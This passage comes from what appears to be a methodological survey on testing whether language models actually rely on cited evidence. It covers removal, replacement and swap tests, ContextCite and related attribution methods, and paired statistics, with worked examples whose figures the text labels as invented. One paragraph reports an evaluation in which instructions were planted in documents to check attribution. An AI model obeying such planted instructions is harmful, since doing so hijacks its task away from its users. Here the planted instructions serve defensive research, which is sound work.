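Comparing generated texts can register differences that have little to do with the loss of evidence. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, and removed single sentences from the documents. Removing the sentence their method ranked highest lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.521, while removing a random sentence lowered it by 0.024, about 5% as much. On BERTScore, where identical texts score 1, the new answers scored 0.509 after the top-ranked sentence was removed and 0.803 after a random one was, so the random removal produced a shift 40% as large. Rewording and run-to-run variation probably account for much of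 the shift after random removal, so a control edit is even more important when the measure compares generated texts.

A judging model can ignore rewording if it receives the question and both answers and decides whether they agree on what was asked. It can recognise that "Lund" and "Lund, Sweden" match, but it also makes errors. The tester should hide which answer came from the edited input, check a sample of verdicts by hand, and have the judge compare pairs of answers to the same unedited input. Any disagreement in those pairs comes from judging errors or random variation in the answers. Refusals need their own category, because "the documents do not give her birthplace" and "Malmö" both differ from "Lund" but show different behaviour.

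Task accuracy is easy to understand and doesn't require comparing answers with each other, but it can fail to show that answers changed, as may have happened in the Natural Questions results from *Rethinking the Reranker*. It is suitable for checking whether the evidence is good enough for the task.

Asking the model how confident it is, say from 0 to 100, works with any model. But the number is also generated text, and it may not match how often the model gives that answer. It may also fall because the edited documents look incomplete, even if the model would still give the same answer. A stated number is more useful when the number is the answer, as with the forecasts in *SAE-Audit*.

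Some providers don't return probabilities. Others return them only for tokens the model has just written, but the tester may need the probability of a response the model no longer writes. In either case, the tester can estimate the probability by running the model repeatedly. Twenty runs on each Halden input might give "Lund" 18 times with all the passages and 3 times without A and B, which is ample evidence of a difference. The isolation loss, from 0.90 to 0.84, is much harder to detect this way. A tester needs about 490 runs on each input to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, whereas one pass on each is enough with access to log-probabilities.

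### ContextCite

The tests so far start from a finished selection, but the log-probability drop can also be used to find the evidence. The simplest way is to leave out one passage at a time and record each drop. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts this to decide which passages supported a response and which merely repeated what the model knew. It sets negative drops to zero, divides each drop by their sum, and counts a passage as support if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. Because the shares sum to 1, they cannot all be below 1/k, so if any drop is positive, even by 0.001, at least one passage counts as support. Requiring a minimum drop would prevent this.

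Leaving out one source at a time takes a call per source and misses combinations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, instead remove many sources at once, at random, and estimate the effect of each from the results. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the documents into d sources, usually sentences, and represent any edited input by a list of d ones and zeros, with 1 for a source that stays and 0 for one that goes.
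2. Draw random lists in which each source has an even chance of staying. Thirty-two lists are often enough.
3. For each list v, compute f(v), the probability of the original response on that input, and convert it to ln(f(v) / (1 − f(v))). This logit has no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the ones and zeros. The weight of each source is its score.

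The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on few sources. In one example, 32 random edits were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Theory suggests that the number of edits needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

A small version of the Halden example shows what the linear model can and cannot represent. Passages C, D and E always stay in. The probabilities for removing A or B alone are invented, like the others. The model is fitted in the ordinary way, without the LASSO penalty.

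| A | B | Probability of "Lund" | Logit | Logit predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | −1.66 | −1.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | −1.73 | −2.37 |

The fitted weights are 1.34 for A and 2.59 for B, so B, the birthplace passage, gets about two thirds of the credit. But A has a large effect when B is present and almost none when B is absent. A's single weight averages over both situations, so every prediction is off by about 0.64.

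Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate such scores in two ways. The *top-k log-probability drop* is the removal drop for the k sources with the highest scores. The *linear datamodeling score* measures how well the scores predict the effects of arbitrary removals. The tester draws new random edits, adds up the scores of the sources that stay in each, and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. A score of 1 means that the sums rank the edits in the same order as the probabilities. This is true in the Halden table, so the fit would score 1 despite its errors. A high score therefore doesn't show that the sources act independently.

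The ContextCite experiments tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, TyDi QA (questions about whole Wikipedia articles) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries), scoring each sentence of a response separately. With 32 edits to the context, ContextCite matched or beat rankings based on leaving out one source, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity. Using more edits, up to 256, could improve it further. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. When only the top-ranked source is removed (k = 1), no method can beat leaving out one source, because it directly measures the drop being scored, but on TyDi QA it would take an average of 166 model calls. A smaller experiment with Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

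ContextCite is fitted to the effects of removing sources, and both evaluation measures reward predicting those effects accurately, so it has the same advantage that LIME had in ERASER. Planted instructions provide a more independent check because the experimenter knows what caused the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents and checked whether ContextCite ranked them first among the sources. They report a success rate above 95% in the main text, but the detailed results are more mixed. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% and 85% in two sets of only about twenty cases each.

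ContextCite can fail when evidence is redundant, because a linear model cannot represent an answer that needs at least one of several sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out a few random edits and computing the linear datamodeling score on them before trusting the weights for a particular answer. Neither of ContextCite's evaluation measures tests sufficiency. SelfCite, a later method for training models to cite, rewards citations when the answer's probability drops a lot without the cited text and drops little when only the cited text is kept.

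### Cheaper estimates

A tester who already has a selection needs only three passes per answer, plus any control edits. Searching for the influential sources takes far more computation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes the computation required by methods that repeatedly alter the input as prohibitive for generated text. Two methods from 2025 reduce it in different circumstances.

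*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that scores sources using the model's attention weights. A large model has many attention heads, and each head produces its own weights for how much it draws on each earlier token. Only some heads track the evidence, so AT2 learns a coefficient for each one. To score a source, it multiplies the attention each head pays to the source while the model writes the response by that head's coefficient, then adds up the results. AT2 learns the coefficients by randomly removing sources from 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, which takes about 64,000 passes. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one pass. Including training, AT2 uses less compute than ContextCite at 32 passes per answer once there are more than roughly 2,000 answers to score.

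AT2 did about as well as ContextCite-style fits with many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average of the attention weights did badly. Coefficients learned on a general set of instructions worked almost as well as those learned on the task itself. AT2's scores are still predictions of what removal would do, so a tester who wants to make a claim about a particular answer should do the removal. AT2 also requires access to the attention weights, which rules out most commercial models. During training, it blocks attention to text instead of deleting it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) approximates the removal of a reasoning step in a similar way.

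The method of Pan and colleagues needs only the log-probabilities of the response tokens, so it can be used on models with closed internals. It treats choosing which sentences to keep as a bandit problem, in which the best options must be found in a limited number of trials. The method estimates each sentence's weight and how uncertain that estimate is. In each round it draws a plausible set of weights, keeps the sentences whose drawn weights are positive, measures the average log-probability of the original response, and updates its estimates. It therefore uses most of its calls on promising combinations, whereas ContextCite chooses all its edits without using earlier results.

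The table shows how much the average log-probability per token drops for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA when the three top-ranked sentences are removed. SHAP, an older method, estimates each sentence's average contribution across many combinations.

| Model calls per answer | Bandit method | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

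The bandit method is much better at 20 calls, but SHAP overtakes it at 100. ContextCite reached 0.591 at 40 calls, but this comparison is less even because ContextCite was fitted to a different target from the average log-probability used by the other two methods. Pan and colleagues give the size of their main test sets as 10,000 examples in one place and 1,000 in another, so the precision of the figures is uncertain. They accessed Llama and Qwen models through commercial interfaces, but this method also can't be used with a provider that returns only text.

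### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. If the tester scores the old answer with the old reasoning still in the prompt, the result is nearly worthless. Suppose the reasoning includes the sentence "Passage B gives her birthplace as Lund". After the tester deletes passage B, the reasoning still contains the answer, so the removal drop will be close to zero. The isolation loss will be close to zero for the same reason. The selection then appears sufficient but not comprehensive, whether or not the model used it.

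*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) shows how strong this effect is likely to be. It cut off the reasoning of models from three families at successive steps and measured the probability of the final answer. In many cases the probability became essentially fixed after a single step, and in some settings up to 87% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. Trimming the last few paragraphs of the old reasoning would therefore not solve the problem.

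The tester has to delete the reasoning and let the model reason afresh on each edited input. The probability of an answer is then an average over the chains of reasoning that the model might write. With K sampled chains z₁ to z_K, the estimate is

p(answer | input) ≈ (1/K) × Σ p(answer | input, zₖ)

A tester without access to probabilities can instead use the share of the K runs that end in the same answer. Sampling these runs adds noise to the test, even if the tester scores the final answer by log-probability.

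Methods for finding evidence have the same problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence depends on the document only through the first, so ContextCite may find no source for it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) argues that ignoring these intermediate steps leaves out parts of the prompt that were necessary for the answer. Its method traces influence through the generated text back to the prompt.

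When a model reasons afresh on each edited input, removing passages may change how much it reasons as well as what information it has. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote significantly different amounts of reasoning for the same mathematical problem depending on the surrounding text, even when that text was irrelevant and they dismissed it in a sentence. Recording the number of reasoning tokens for every input, including the control edits, reveals such changes.

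### Repeats and paired statistics

A model can give different answers to the same input. Before interpreting the effect of any edit, the tester should run each unedited input twice and count how often the two answers disagree. If they disagree on 15% of questions, a change rate of 18% after removing the evidence does little to show that the removal affected the answers.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error. *Prediction noise* comes from the model answering the same question differently each time, and *data noise* comes from which questions were sampled. Averaging over repeats reduces only the prediction noise. Wang compares pairs of models, but the same statistics apply to one model on two versions of an input. The most important step is to pair the results by question, subtracting the result after the control edit from the result after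 removing the evidence. The average difference divided by its standard error gives a z-score, and with more than about 100 questions, a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose that a tester has 200 questions and one run per edit, with these invented results:

| | Answer changed after control edit | Answer unchanged after control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed after removing the evidence | 36 | 24 |
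| Answer unchanged after removing the evidence | 8 | 132 |

The change rates are 30% after removal and 22% after the control edit. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the 8-point difference has a standard error of 4.4 points and a z-score of 1.8, which is not significant. Pairing the results by question lowers the standard error to 2.8 points and raises the z-score to 2.9, because it accounts for some questions being unstable under any edit. The same calculation works for log-probability drops, but a few very large drops can dominate the average. A sign test guards against this by counting only how often the removal drop exceeds the control drop.

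Repeats help further. With N questions and K runs of each edit, the standard error of the paired difference is

√((D + P/K) / N)

where D is the data variance and P the prediction variance. On MATH500, a set of mathematical problems, Wang found that the standard error from data was typically less than half of that from prediction, so D was less than a quarter of P. The table below assumes D = 0.03 and P = 0.12, close to the total variance in the example. The ratio may be different for edited documents, and a tester can estimate it from a pilot run with a few repeats.

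| Runs per edit | Smallest significant difference with 200 questions | Questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 points | 471 |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 170 |
| 20 | 2.6 points | 113 |

Five repeats bring most of the benefit, but they take more model calls than adding questions does, since 170 questions with five runs each take 850 calls per edit and 471 questions with one run each take 471. Adding questions is therefore the better choice when plenty are available, and repeating runs is better for a small hand-checked set. In Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest significant difference between two models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

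For a claim about one particular answer, data noise doesn't matter, and only repeated runs can reduce the uncertainty. Claims about a whole system need independent questions. If ten questions share a document, one odd passage can affect all ten, so the tester should treat them as a group when calculating the standard error.

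## Removing the evidence and keeping only the evidence

Whichever measure of change a tester uses, the basic experiment runs the model on each question under four conditions:

1. *None*: the question with no documents.
2. *All*: the question with all the documents. This run produces the answer and the selection.
3. *Removed*: all the documents except the selected evidence.
4. *Selection only*: the selected evidence and nothing else.

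All runs use the same selection, instructions and passage order, so they differ only in their evidence. The ERASER scores use the last three conditions. Adding the first condition shows whether a drop of 0.3 is everything the documents contributed or only a third of it.

### Scores relative to what the documents add

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, turn the four results into two ratios:

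recovery = (selection only − none) / (all − none)

removal impact = (all − removed) / (all − none)

The denominator in both scores is the gain from having the documents rather than none. Recovery is the share of that gain the selection provides on its own, and removal impact is the share lost when the selection is removed. Higher is better for both, unlike the ERASER scores, where higher comprehensiveness but lower sufficiency is better. Their geometric mean, √(recovery × removal impact), gives a single overall score.

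In the original Halden example, recovery is 0.93, as calculated earlier with Basu and Chakraborty's normalization. Removal impact is 0.75/0.85 = 0.88, and the geometric mean of the two is 0.91. This calculation uses probabilities for one question. Trinh and colleagues use accuracies over a dataset, so their scores describe how well a method selects evidence on average and don't apply to any single answer.

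*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) had earlier used the same two ratios, with probabilities, for text classifiers, and called the denominator the *null difference*. In one example, a classifier for detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments found none in "makes sense . have a good one". The human-marked evidence looked almost perfectly sufficient, but the classifier also predicted "no attack" for an empty input, so any selection would have passed. After normalization, the evidence for "no attack" was barely more informative than an empty text.

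Removal impact also equals 1 minus the recovery of everything outside the selection. If recovery is 1.00 and removal impact is 0.44, the unselected text alone recovers 56% of the gain. The selection and the rest then overlap, because their separate contributions add up to 156% of what they achieve together. A sum below 100% would mean that part of the gain requires both. The geometric mean hides this difference, since 1.00 and 0.44 give the same 0.66 as two scores of 0.66, so the two ratios should always be reported with it.

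A small denominator makes both ratios unreliable. Suppose the founder of the Halden Museum were famous, so that the model gave "Lund" a probability of 0.88 with no passages, 0.90 with all of them and 0.86 with only A and B. Recovery would be −0.02/0.02 = −1, although the three probabilities are almost the same. Carton and colleagues limit the scores to between 0 and 1, which turns the −1 into a 0 that looks like an ordinary failure. It is safer to average the probabilities for each condition over all the questions, then divide once. For this question and the original one, that gives a recovery of 0.89, whereas averaging the two questions' recoveries gives −0.04. A tester should also report the denominator, and leave out the ratios when the denominator is no larger than the noise between repeated runs.

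### Three reasons why an answer survives removal

If the model gives the same answer without the selected evidence, it may never have used that evidence, which would count against the selection. The result doesn't count against the selection if the model used the evidence but could also get the same content from elsewhere in the input, or if it had already learned the answer in training.

A variant of the Halden example shows how redundant evidence produces this result. Suppose someone rewrites passage C to name the museum's founder as plainly as A does. The numbers below are invented for this variant.

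| Passages removed | Probability of "Lund" |
|---|---|
| None of them | 0.90 |
| A | 0.86 |
| B | 0.12 |
| C | 0.88 |
| A and C | 0.36 |
| All five | 0.05 |

Removing A alone changes almost nothing, so that test would suggest that the model ignored A. The last row shows that the model did not answer from prior knowledge. The row for A and C shows that it needed to know who founded the museum, which it could learn from either one. B has no substitute, so removing it alone is enough to lose the answer.

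Further runs can separate the three explanations:

| Further run | The model never used the selection | The evidence is redundant | The model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer stays |
| Remove the selection and every copy of its content | Answer stays | Answer changes | Answer stays |
| Selection only | Answer changes, unless the selection happens to support it | Answer stays, if the selection is complete | Answer stays |

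More than one explanation can apply at once. A model may partly know an answer already and also find it in two passages, and then the results will not clearly match any single row of the table.

### Checking for prior knowledge

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, describe two ways researchers have checked what a model knows. One is to use dates, since a model can't have learned a fact newer than its training data. The other is to ask the model the question without any context. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses the second method to identify questions that the model answers correctly from the query alone, and reports results on them separately. Testers can split their questions the same way, but to study reliance they should put a question in the "known" group whenever the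 model gives the same answer with and without documents, right or wrong, because a model can also hold a false belief that matches a document.

A model may do worse after the selected evidence is removed than with no documents at all, which gives a removal impact above 1. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues (2024) on six language models. When they put a passage in front of a question that a model could answer from memory, the model no longer gave the answer it had learned in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. The unselected passages are still in the input after removal and may have this effect.

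The error can also go the other way, because the remaining text may help the model recall something it knows. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol questions about long reports and covered the region that contained the answer. Among the questions that the model could not answer without the report, it could still answer 19 after this edit, even though the fact seemed to appear nowhere else. In five of these cases, the model had recalled the published source. It could probably identify the report from the uncovered pages, but not from the question alone. An extra run with irrelevant passages of similar length helps to detect suppression, but not this kind of recall.

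### What happens when a model learns the material

Trinh and colleagues studied prior knowledge by teaching it to the models. They took 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and gave each one six passages. Three came from a collection on which they later fine-tuned the models, and three came from a collection that they kept out of training. GPT-4o joined the six passages into one continuous text. Four methods then ranked the passages by their contribution to the answer:

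- *ContextCite* fits a linear model to random removals.
- *AttriBoT* approximates the effect of leaving out one passage at a time.
- *TokenShapley* compares the model's internal representations of the response and the passages.
- *TracLLM* repeatedly divides the text in half and follows the most promising parts.

The table gives recovery and removal impact before fine-tuning, when the selection is the three top-ranked passages.

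| Method | Llama-3-8B: recovery / impact | Qwen3-8B: recovery / impact | Qwen3-32B: recovery / impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.35 | 0.78 / 0.19 |
| AttriBoT | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.78 / 0.24 |
| TokenShapley | 0.30 / 0.06 | 0.72 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.24 |
| TracLLM | 0.75 / 0.38 | 0.86 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.44 |

On Qwen3-32B, the three passages TracLLM selected provided the whole benefit of the documents, but removing them eliminated only 44% of it. Redundancy is the likely reason, since the retrieval step chose all six passages for their relevance to the question and its correct answer, and the remaining three could often replace the ones removed. The other methods show the same pattern on this model, with recovery of at least 0.78 and removal impact of at most 0.24. The experiment did not test randomly selected passages, and three random passages out of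 six might also have recovered much of the benefit.

The Llama scores need particular caution. All 18 scores for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, over selections of one, two and three passages, are multiples of one eighth, apart from rounding. This would happen if the documents had raised the number of correct answers by only eight, because each question would then move a score by 0.125. TracLLM's removal impact also falls from 0.75 when its top passage is removed to 0.38 when its top two are, although removing more evidence should increase it. Trinh and colleagues report accuracy with no documents (42.2% for Llama-3-8B and 53.8% for Qwen3-8B) but not with all of them, so readers can't check the denominators.

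Fine-tuning raised those accuracies without documents to 76.6% and 96.8%. On the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, documents could add at most 3.2 percentage points, which is far too small a denominator for the ratios. Trinh and colleagues therefore calculated the two ratios only on the original models and used the fine-tuned ones to check whether each method still ranked the passages in the same order. They measured agreement by *rank-biased overlap*, which is 1 for identical rankings and here gives half its weight to the top-ranked passage. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so some of the rankings barely carried over.

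They regard this instability as a fault, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. That expectation is reasonable for a method that looks for support but wrong for one that measures reliance, since a model that has learned the answer may no longer rely on the passage, and the passage's score should then fall. It is also unclear how much of the change came from the new knowledge. ContextCite's random removals alone can reorder passages, and a comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated text would have shown how much any training changes the rankings.

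Low scores did not show which passages the model had learned. Trinh and colleagues used each method's scores to guess whether a passage came from the training collection, and the best result was 52% correct, where chance is 50%. A tester therefore still needs to run the model without documents to find out what it already knows.

Trinh and colleagues' results also support the earlier concern that measures based on the probability of the response favour methods built on the same kind of removal. On TyDi QA with Qwen3-32B, ContextCite had a linear datamodeling score of 0.90 and TracLLM had 0.67. On the cybersecurity questions, TracLLM had the higher geometric mean of recovery and removal impact, at 0.66 to ContextCite's 0.38. The change of dataset may explain part of this reversal, but Trinh and colleagues' own scores also favour TracLLM. It rates a group of passages partly by how much they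 raise the probability of the response on their own, and partly by how much it falls without them. These quantities are similar to recovery and removal impact, so TracLLM has the same kind of advantage on those scores that ContextCite has on the linear datamodeling score.

### Removing every copy of a fact

Redundant evidence is common in real documents. Yuan and colleagues examined questions about long PDF files in which earlier annotators had marked the page with the answer. For 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, the file stated the same fact with the same value in another place, often because a sentence repeated a number from a chart. The share was 54% for financial reports and 4% for tutorial slides. A language model searched for these copies, and two people who checked part of its work found some it had missed, so the true overall share may be closer to 30%.

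Yuan and colleagues then measured how much such copies affect a removal test. They gave models six pages at a time and used grey boxes to cover either the marked region or every known instance of the fact. For the text-only model, they replaced the lines with a marker. The table shows how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

| Model | Answers tested | Correct after covering the marked region | Correct after covering every instance | Facts with no known copy: correct after covering the marked region |
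|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers survived the first edit but not the second. In all these cases, a test that removes only one region would have missed the model's dependence on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed between 4% and 10% of the answers, so the act of covering text explains only a small part of the effect. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose them to include copies, so the percentages don't measure how often a typical removal test goes wrong. Some answers survived the second edit because the fact was still visible in a picture or logo, so the results understate the effect of redundancy.

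Removing one region shows whether the model needed that region, and removing every instance of a fact shows whether it needed the fact. If two regions state the same fact, neither edit shows which of them the model read. In the Halden variant, removing A and C together establishes that the model used the founder's name, but a citation to A would still be unfaithful if the model took the name from C.

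Some systems remove the region that a model cites and withhold the answer if it doesn't change, on the assumption that the model was not using the document. Such a system would have withheld 86% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers to questions with copies if the model had always cited the marked region.

A tester usually has no list of copies and must find them. Yuan and colleagues had a model state the selected fact in one sentence, then searched the document for passages with the same key words or numbers. The model then checked whether each passage established the fact by itself. Covering the passages that passed this check lowered survival to between 32% and 38%, which closed 78% of the gap between covering the marked region and covering all known instances. Covering every passage with a matching word or number lowered survival further but removed three times as much text, because a figure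 such as "41%" can refer to different things in the same document.

When a full search is too expensive, removing parts of the selection at random gives a cheaper clue. Carton and colleagues drop a growing share of the selected words and put them back into the rest of the text, then track sufficiency and comprehensiveness as the selection shrinks. The combination of the two curves indicates how the selected words work together:

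| As the selection shrinks | Comprehensiveness falls quickly | Comprehensiveness falls slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency falls quickly | Each word carries its own information | The words work only in combination |
| Sufficiency falls slowly | The words repeat one another | Many of the words are irrelevant |

This method detects repetition within the selection, which is useful when a model cites five passages for one fact, but it can't detect a copy that the selector left out.

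Redundancy also makes it difficult to score each passage fairly. *Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, address this by averaging what a passage adds over every order in which the passages could be added. In the Halden variant, with B, D and E always present, A raises the probability of "Lund" by 0.52 if it is added before C and by 0.04 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0.28. C's is 0.26. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.36 to 0.90, whereas removing one passage at a time gives A a score of 0.04 and C a score of 0.02. *MaxShapley* (2025) applies this idea to search engines that write answers, where sources both add distinct information and repeat one another. It divides an answer into key points, rates how well each source supports each point, and counts only the best support available for each. Sources that repeat one another therefore share credit, but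 the ratings measure only support, so a passage can receive credit for a point that the model never took from it.

### Removing, replacing and duplicating one passage

Removing evidence also shortens the input, and one way to examine this effect is to replace the evidence with other text. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tests three edits to the input, using questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A search step gave the model five passages, and the model returned an answer, its confidence and the passages it had used. Jain and Vedam chose one target passage per question and removed it, replaced it with a related passage that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it. The table gives the share of correct answers.

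| Dataset and model | Questions | Unedited | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B | 200 | 0.585 | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.585 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B | 100 | 0.540 | 0.390 | 0.370 | 0.510 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 0.690 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.670 |

Replacing a passage did about as much damage as removing it in all three settings. Since replacement keeps five passages in the input, the missing fact probably caused most of the damage, rather than the shorter input. The choice of replacement made no difference to correctness. With Qwen-3 8B on about 99 HotpotQA questions, 0.354 of the answers were correct whether the replacement was a random passage, one similar to the question or one similar to the target.

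With no passages, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Removing one of the five passages therefore had an impact of (0.585 − 0.285) / (0.585 − 0.22) = 0.82. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jain and Vedam told the model to answer from its own knowledge when it had no passages, but only from the context in every other run. After removal, the model may have withheld answers it knew. They didn't run GPT-5.2 without passages, so its smaller relative fall could reflect more prior knowledge or better use of the other four passages. *CUE-R* also has no run with only the selected evidence, so it can't measure recovery.

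These effects are larger than an ordinary test of citations would find because of how Jain and Vedam chose the passages. They preferred passages that the model said it had used and that the dataset also listed as support for the correct answer. An ordinary test has only the model's citations to go by, so it will sometimes remove passages that don't support the answer.

Duplication left correctness on HotpotQA unchanged for Qwen-3 8B, but Jain and Vedam argue that it still altered the model's behaviour. Their measure, *trace divergence*, weights changes in the passages the model reports using at 0.5, a changed answer at 0.3 and changes in stated confidence at 0.2. It averaged 0.074 after duplication, which they report as significantly different from zero. But the measure can't be negative, so any change in any run puts the average above zero, and only a repeat of the unedited run could show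 whether 0.074 is unusual. The average after removal was 0.632, but part of that follows automatically from removing passages. If the model originally reported two passages and one is removed, the divergence is at least 0.25 even when the answer and confidence stay the same.

### Removing two supporting passages together

Jain and Vedam also tested pairs of passages on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. Removing the first passage lowered F1 against the correct answer by 0.205 on average, removing the second lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. They conclude that removing both does far more harm than removing either one. The combined fall also exceeds the sum of the single falls, 0.391, which seems to show that the passages interact strongly.

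However, their results also include a comparison within each question, between joint removal and whichever single removal did more damage. There, the average excess is only 0.046. The two results are compatible because the decisive passage differs from question to question, as in this invented case:

| | Fall without passage 1 | Fall without passage 2 | Fall without both | Excess over the worse single removal |
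|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question X | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Question Y | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Joint removal looks twice as harmful in the averages, although in each question it does exactly as much harm as removing the one passage that matters. The *CUE-R* figures imply something similar. If joint removal caused an average fall of 0.493, which was 0.046 more than the worse single removal, then the worse single removal caused an average fall of about 0.447. The two single falls add up to 0.391, so the milder one must have averaged about −0.056, a slight improvement. In most of these questions, then, one passage accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the other was unnecessary or even distracting.

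A real interaction remains in a minority of cases. For 10 of the 51 questions, joint removal did more harm than the worse single removal. For seven of those, or about 14% of the 51 (95% confidence interval roughly 7% to 26%), neither single removal did any harm. In one example, the model had to identify a book series from two articles, and it answered correctly with either article missing but incorrectly with both missing. An answer that survives each single removal but not the joint one has two supports, either of which is enough. Jain and Vedam instead call such passages complementary and describe the risk as one of passages that are "jointly necessary". But if the model had needed both articles, removing either would have broken the answer, and removing the second would have done no further harm.

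## Swapping and corrupting the evidence

A swap is a more specific test than a removal because the tester predicts which new answer the model will give, not just a loss of confidence in the old one, which can happen for many reasons. In the original Halden example, the tester changes "Lund" to "Uppsala" in passage B, leaves everything else as it was and runs the model again. Suppose the model now gives "Uppsala" a probability of 0.78, "Lund" 0.09 and all other answers together 0.13 (the numbers are again invented). A confusing input could have lowered the probability of "Lund", but it is very unlikely to have raised the probability of "Uppsala" so far above that of every other town.

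*Search From the Start* (2026), a paper on pretraining language models to use search, scores such changes by the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the substituted one. One of its edits changes Albert Einstein's birth year from 1879 to 1889. In the Halden example, if "Uppsala" had a probability of 0.01 before the edit, the difference falls from ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50 to ln(0.09/0.78) = −2.16. If an edit instead halves the probability of both answers, say because the model becomes more likely to decline to answer, this difference stays the same, while the removal drop would be 0.69.

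A model could still answer "Uppsala" by copying the only birthplace it finds, without connecting it to the museum. To check for this, the tester makes a swap at the other end of the chain. The tester first adds a passage that gives another woman's birthplace as Kalmar, which should not change the answer, and then replaces the founder's name with hers in A and C. A model that connects the passages will now answer "Kalmar", though neither edited passage mentions that town.

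Swap and removal tests can give different results. Suppose the founder is famous, and the model answers "Lund" when B is removed but "Uppsala" when B is edited to give that answer. The model can answer from its training, but it follows the passage when the two conflict. The passage can control the answer without being necessary for it, so the tester should report both results.

### Four outcomes and what they suggest

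| Answer after the swap | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the edit ("Uppsala") | The model takes the birthplace from passage B | It copied the only birthplace in the input |
| Keeps the old answer ("Lund") | The model did not use passage B | It knew the answer, found it in another passage or rejected the edited text |
| Declines | The edit affected the model, so passage B matters to it | The edit made the text contradictory, or the model often declines |
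| Gives a third answer ("Malmö") | The edit unsettled the old answer without establishing the new one | The scoring missed a variant of one of the expected answers |

A common summary of these outcomes comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their *memorization ratio* is

M = p(old) / (p(old) + p(new))

where p(old) is the share of questions on which the model keeps its old answer and p(new) is the share on which it follows the edit. The ratio ignores the other two outcomes. A model that keeps 50 of 100 old answers and follows 50 edits scores 0.5, and so does a model that keeps two, follows two and gives a third answer to the other 96. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes a further limit. The ratio cannot separate cases in which the model may never have known the original answer, because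 it is low for all of them. Reporting all four shares avoids the first problem, and a run without documents helps with the second.

### Building the edits

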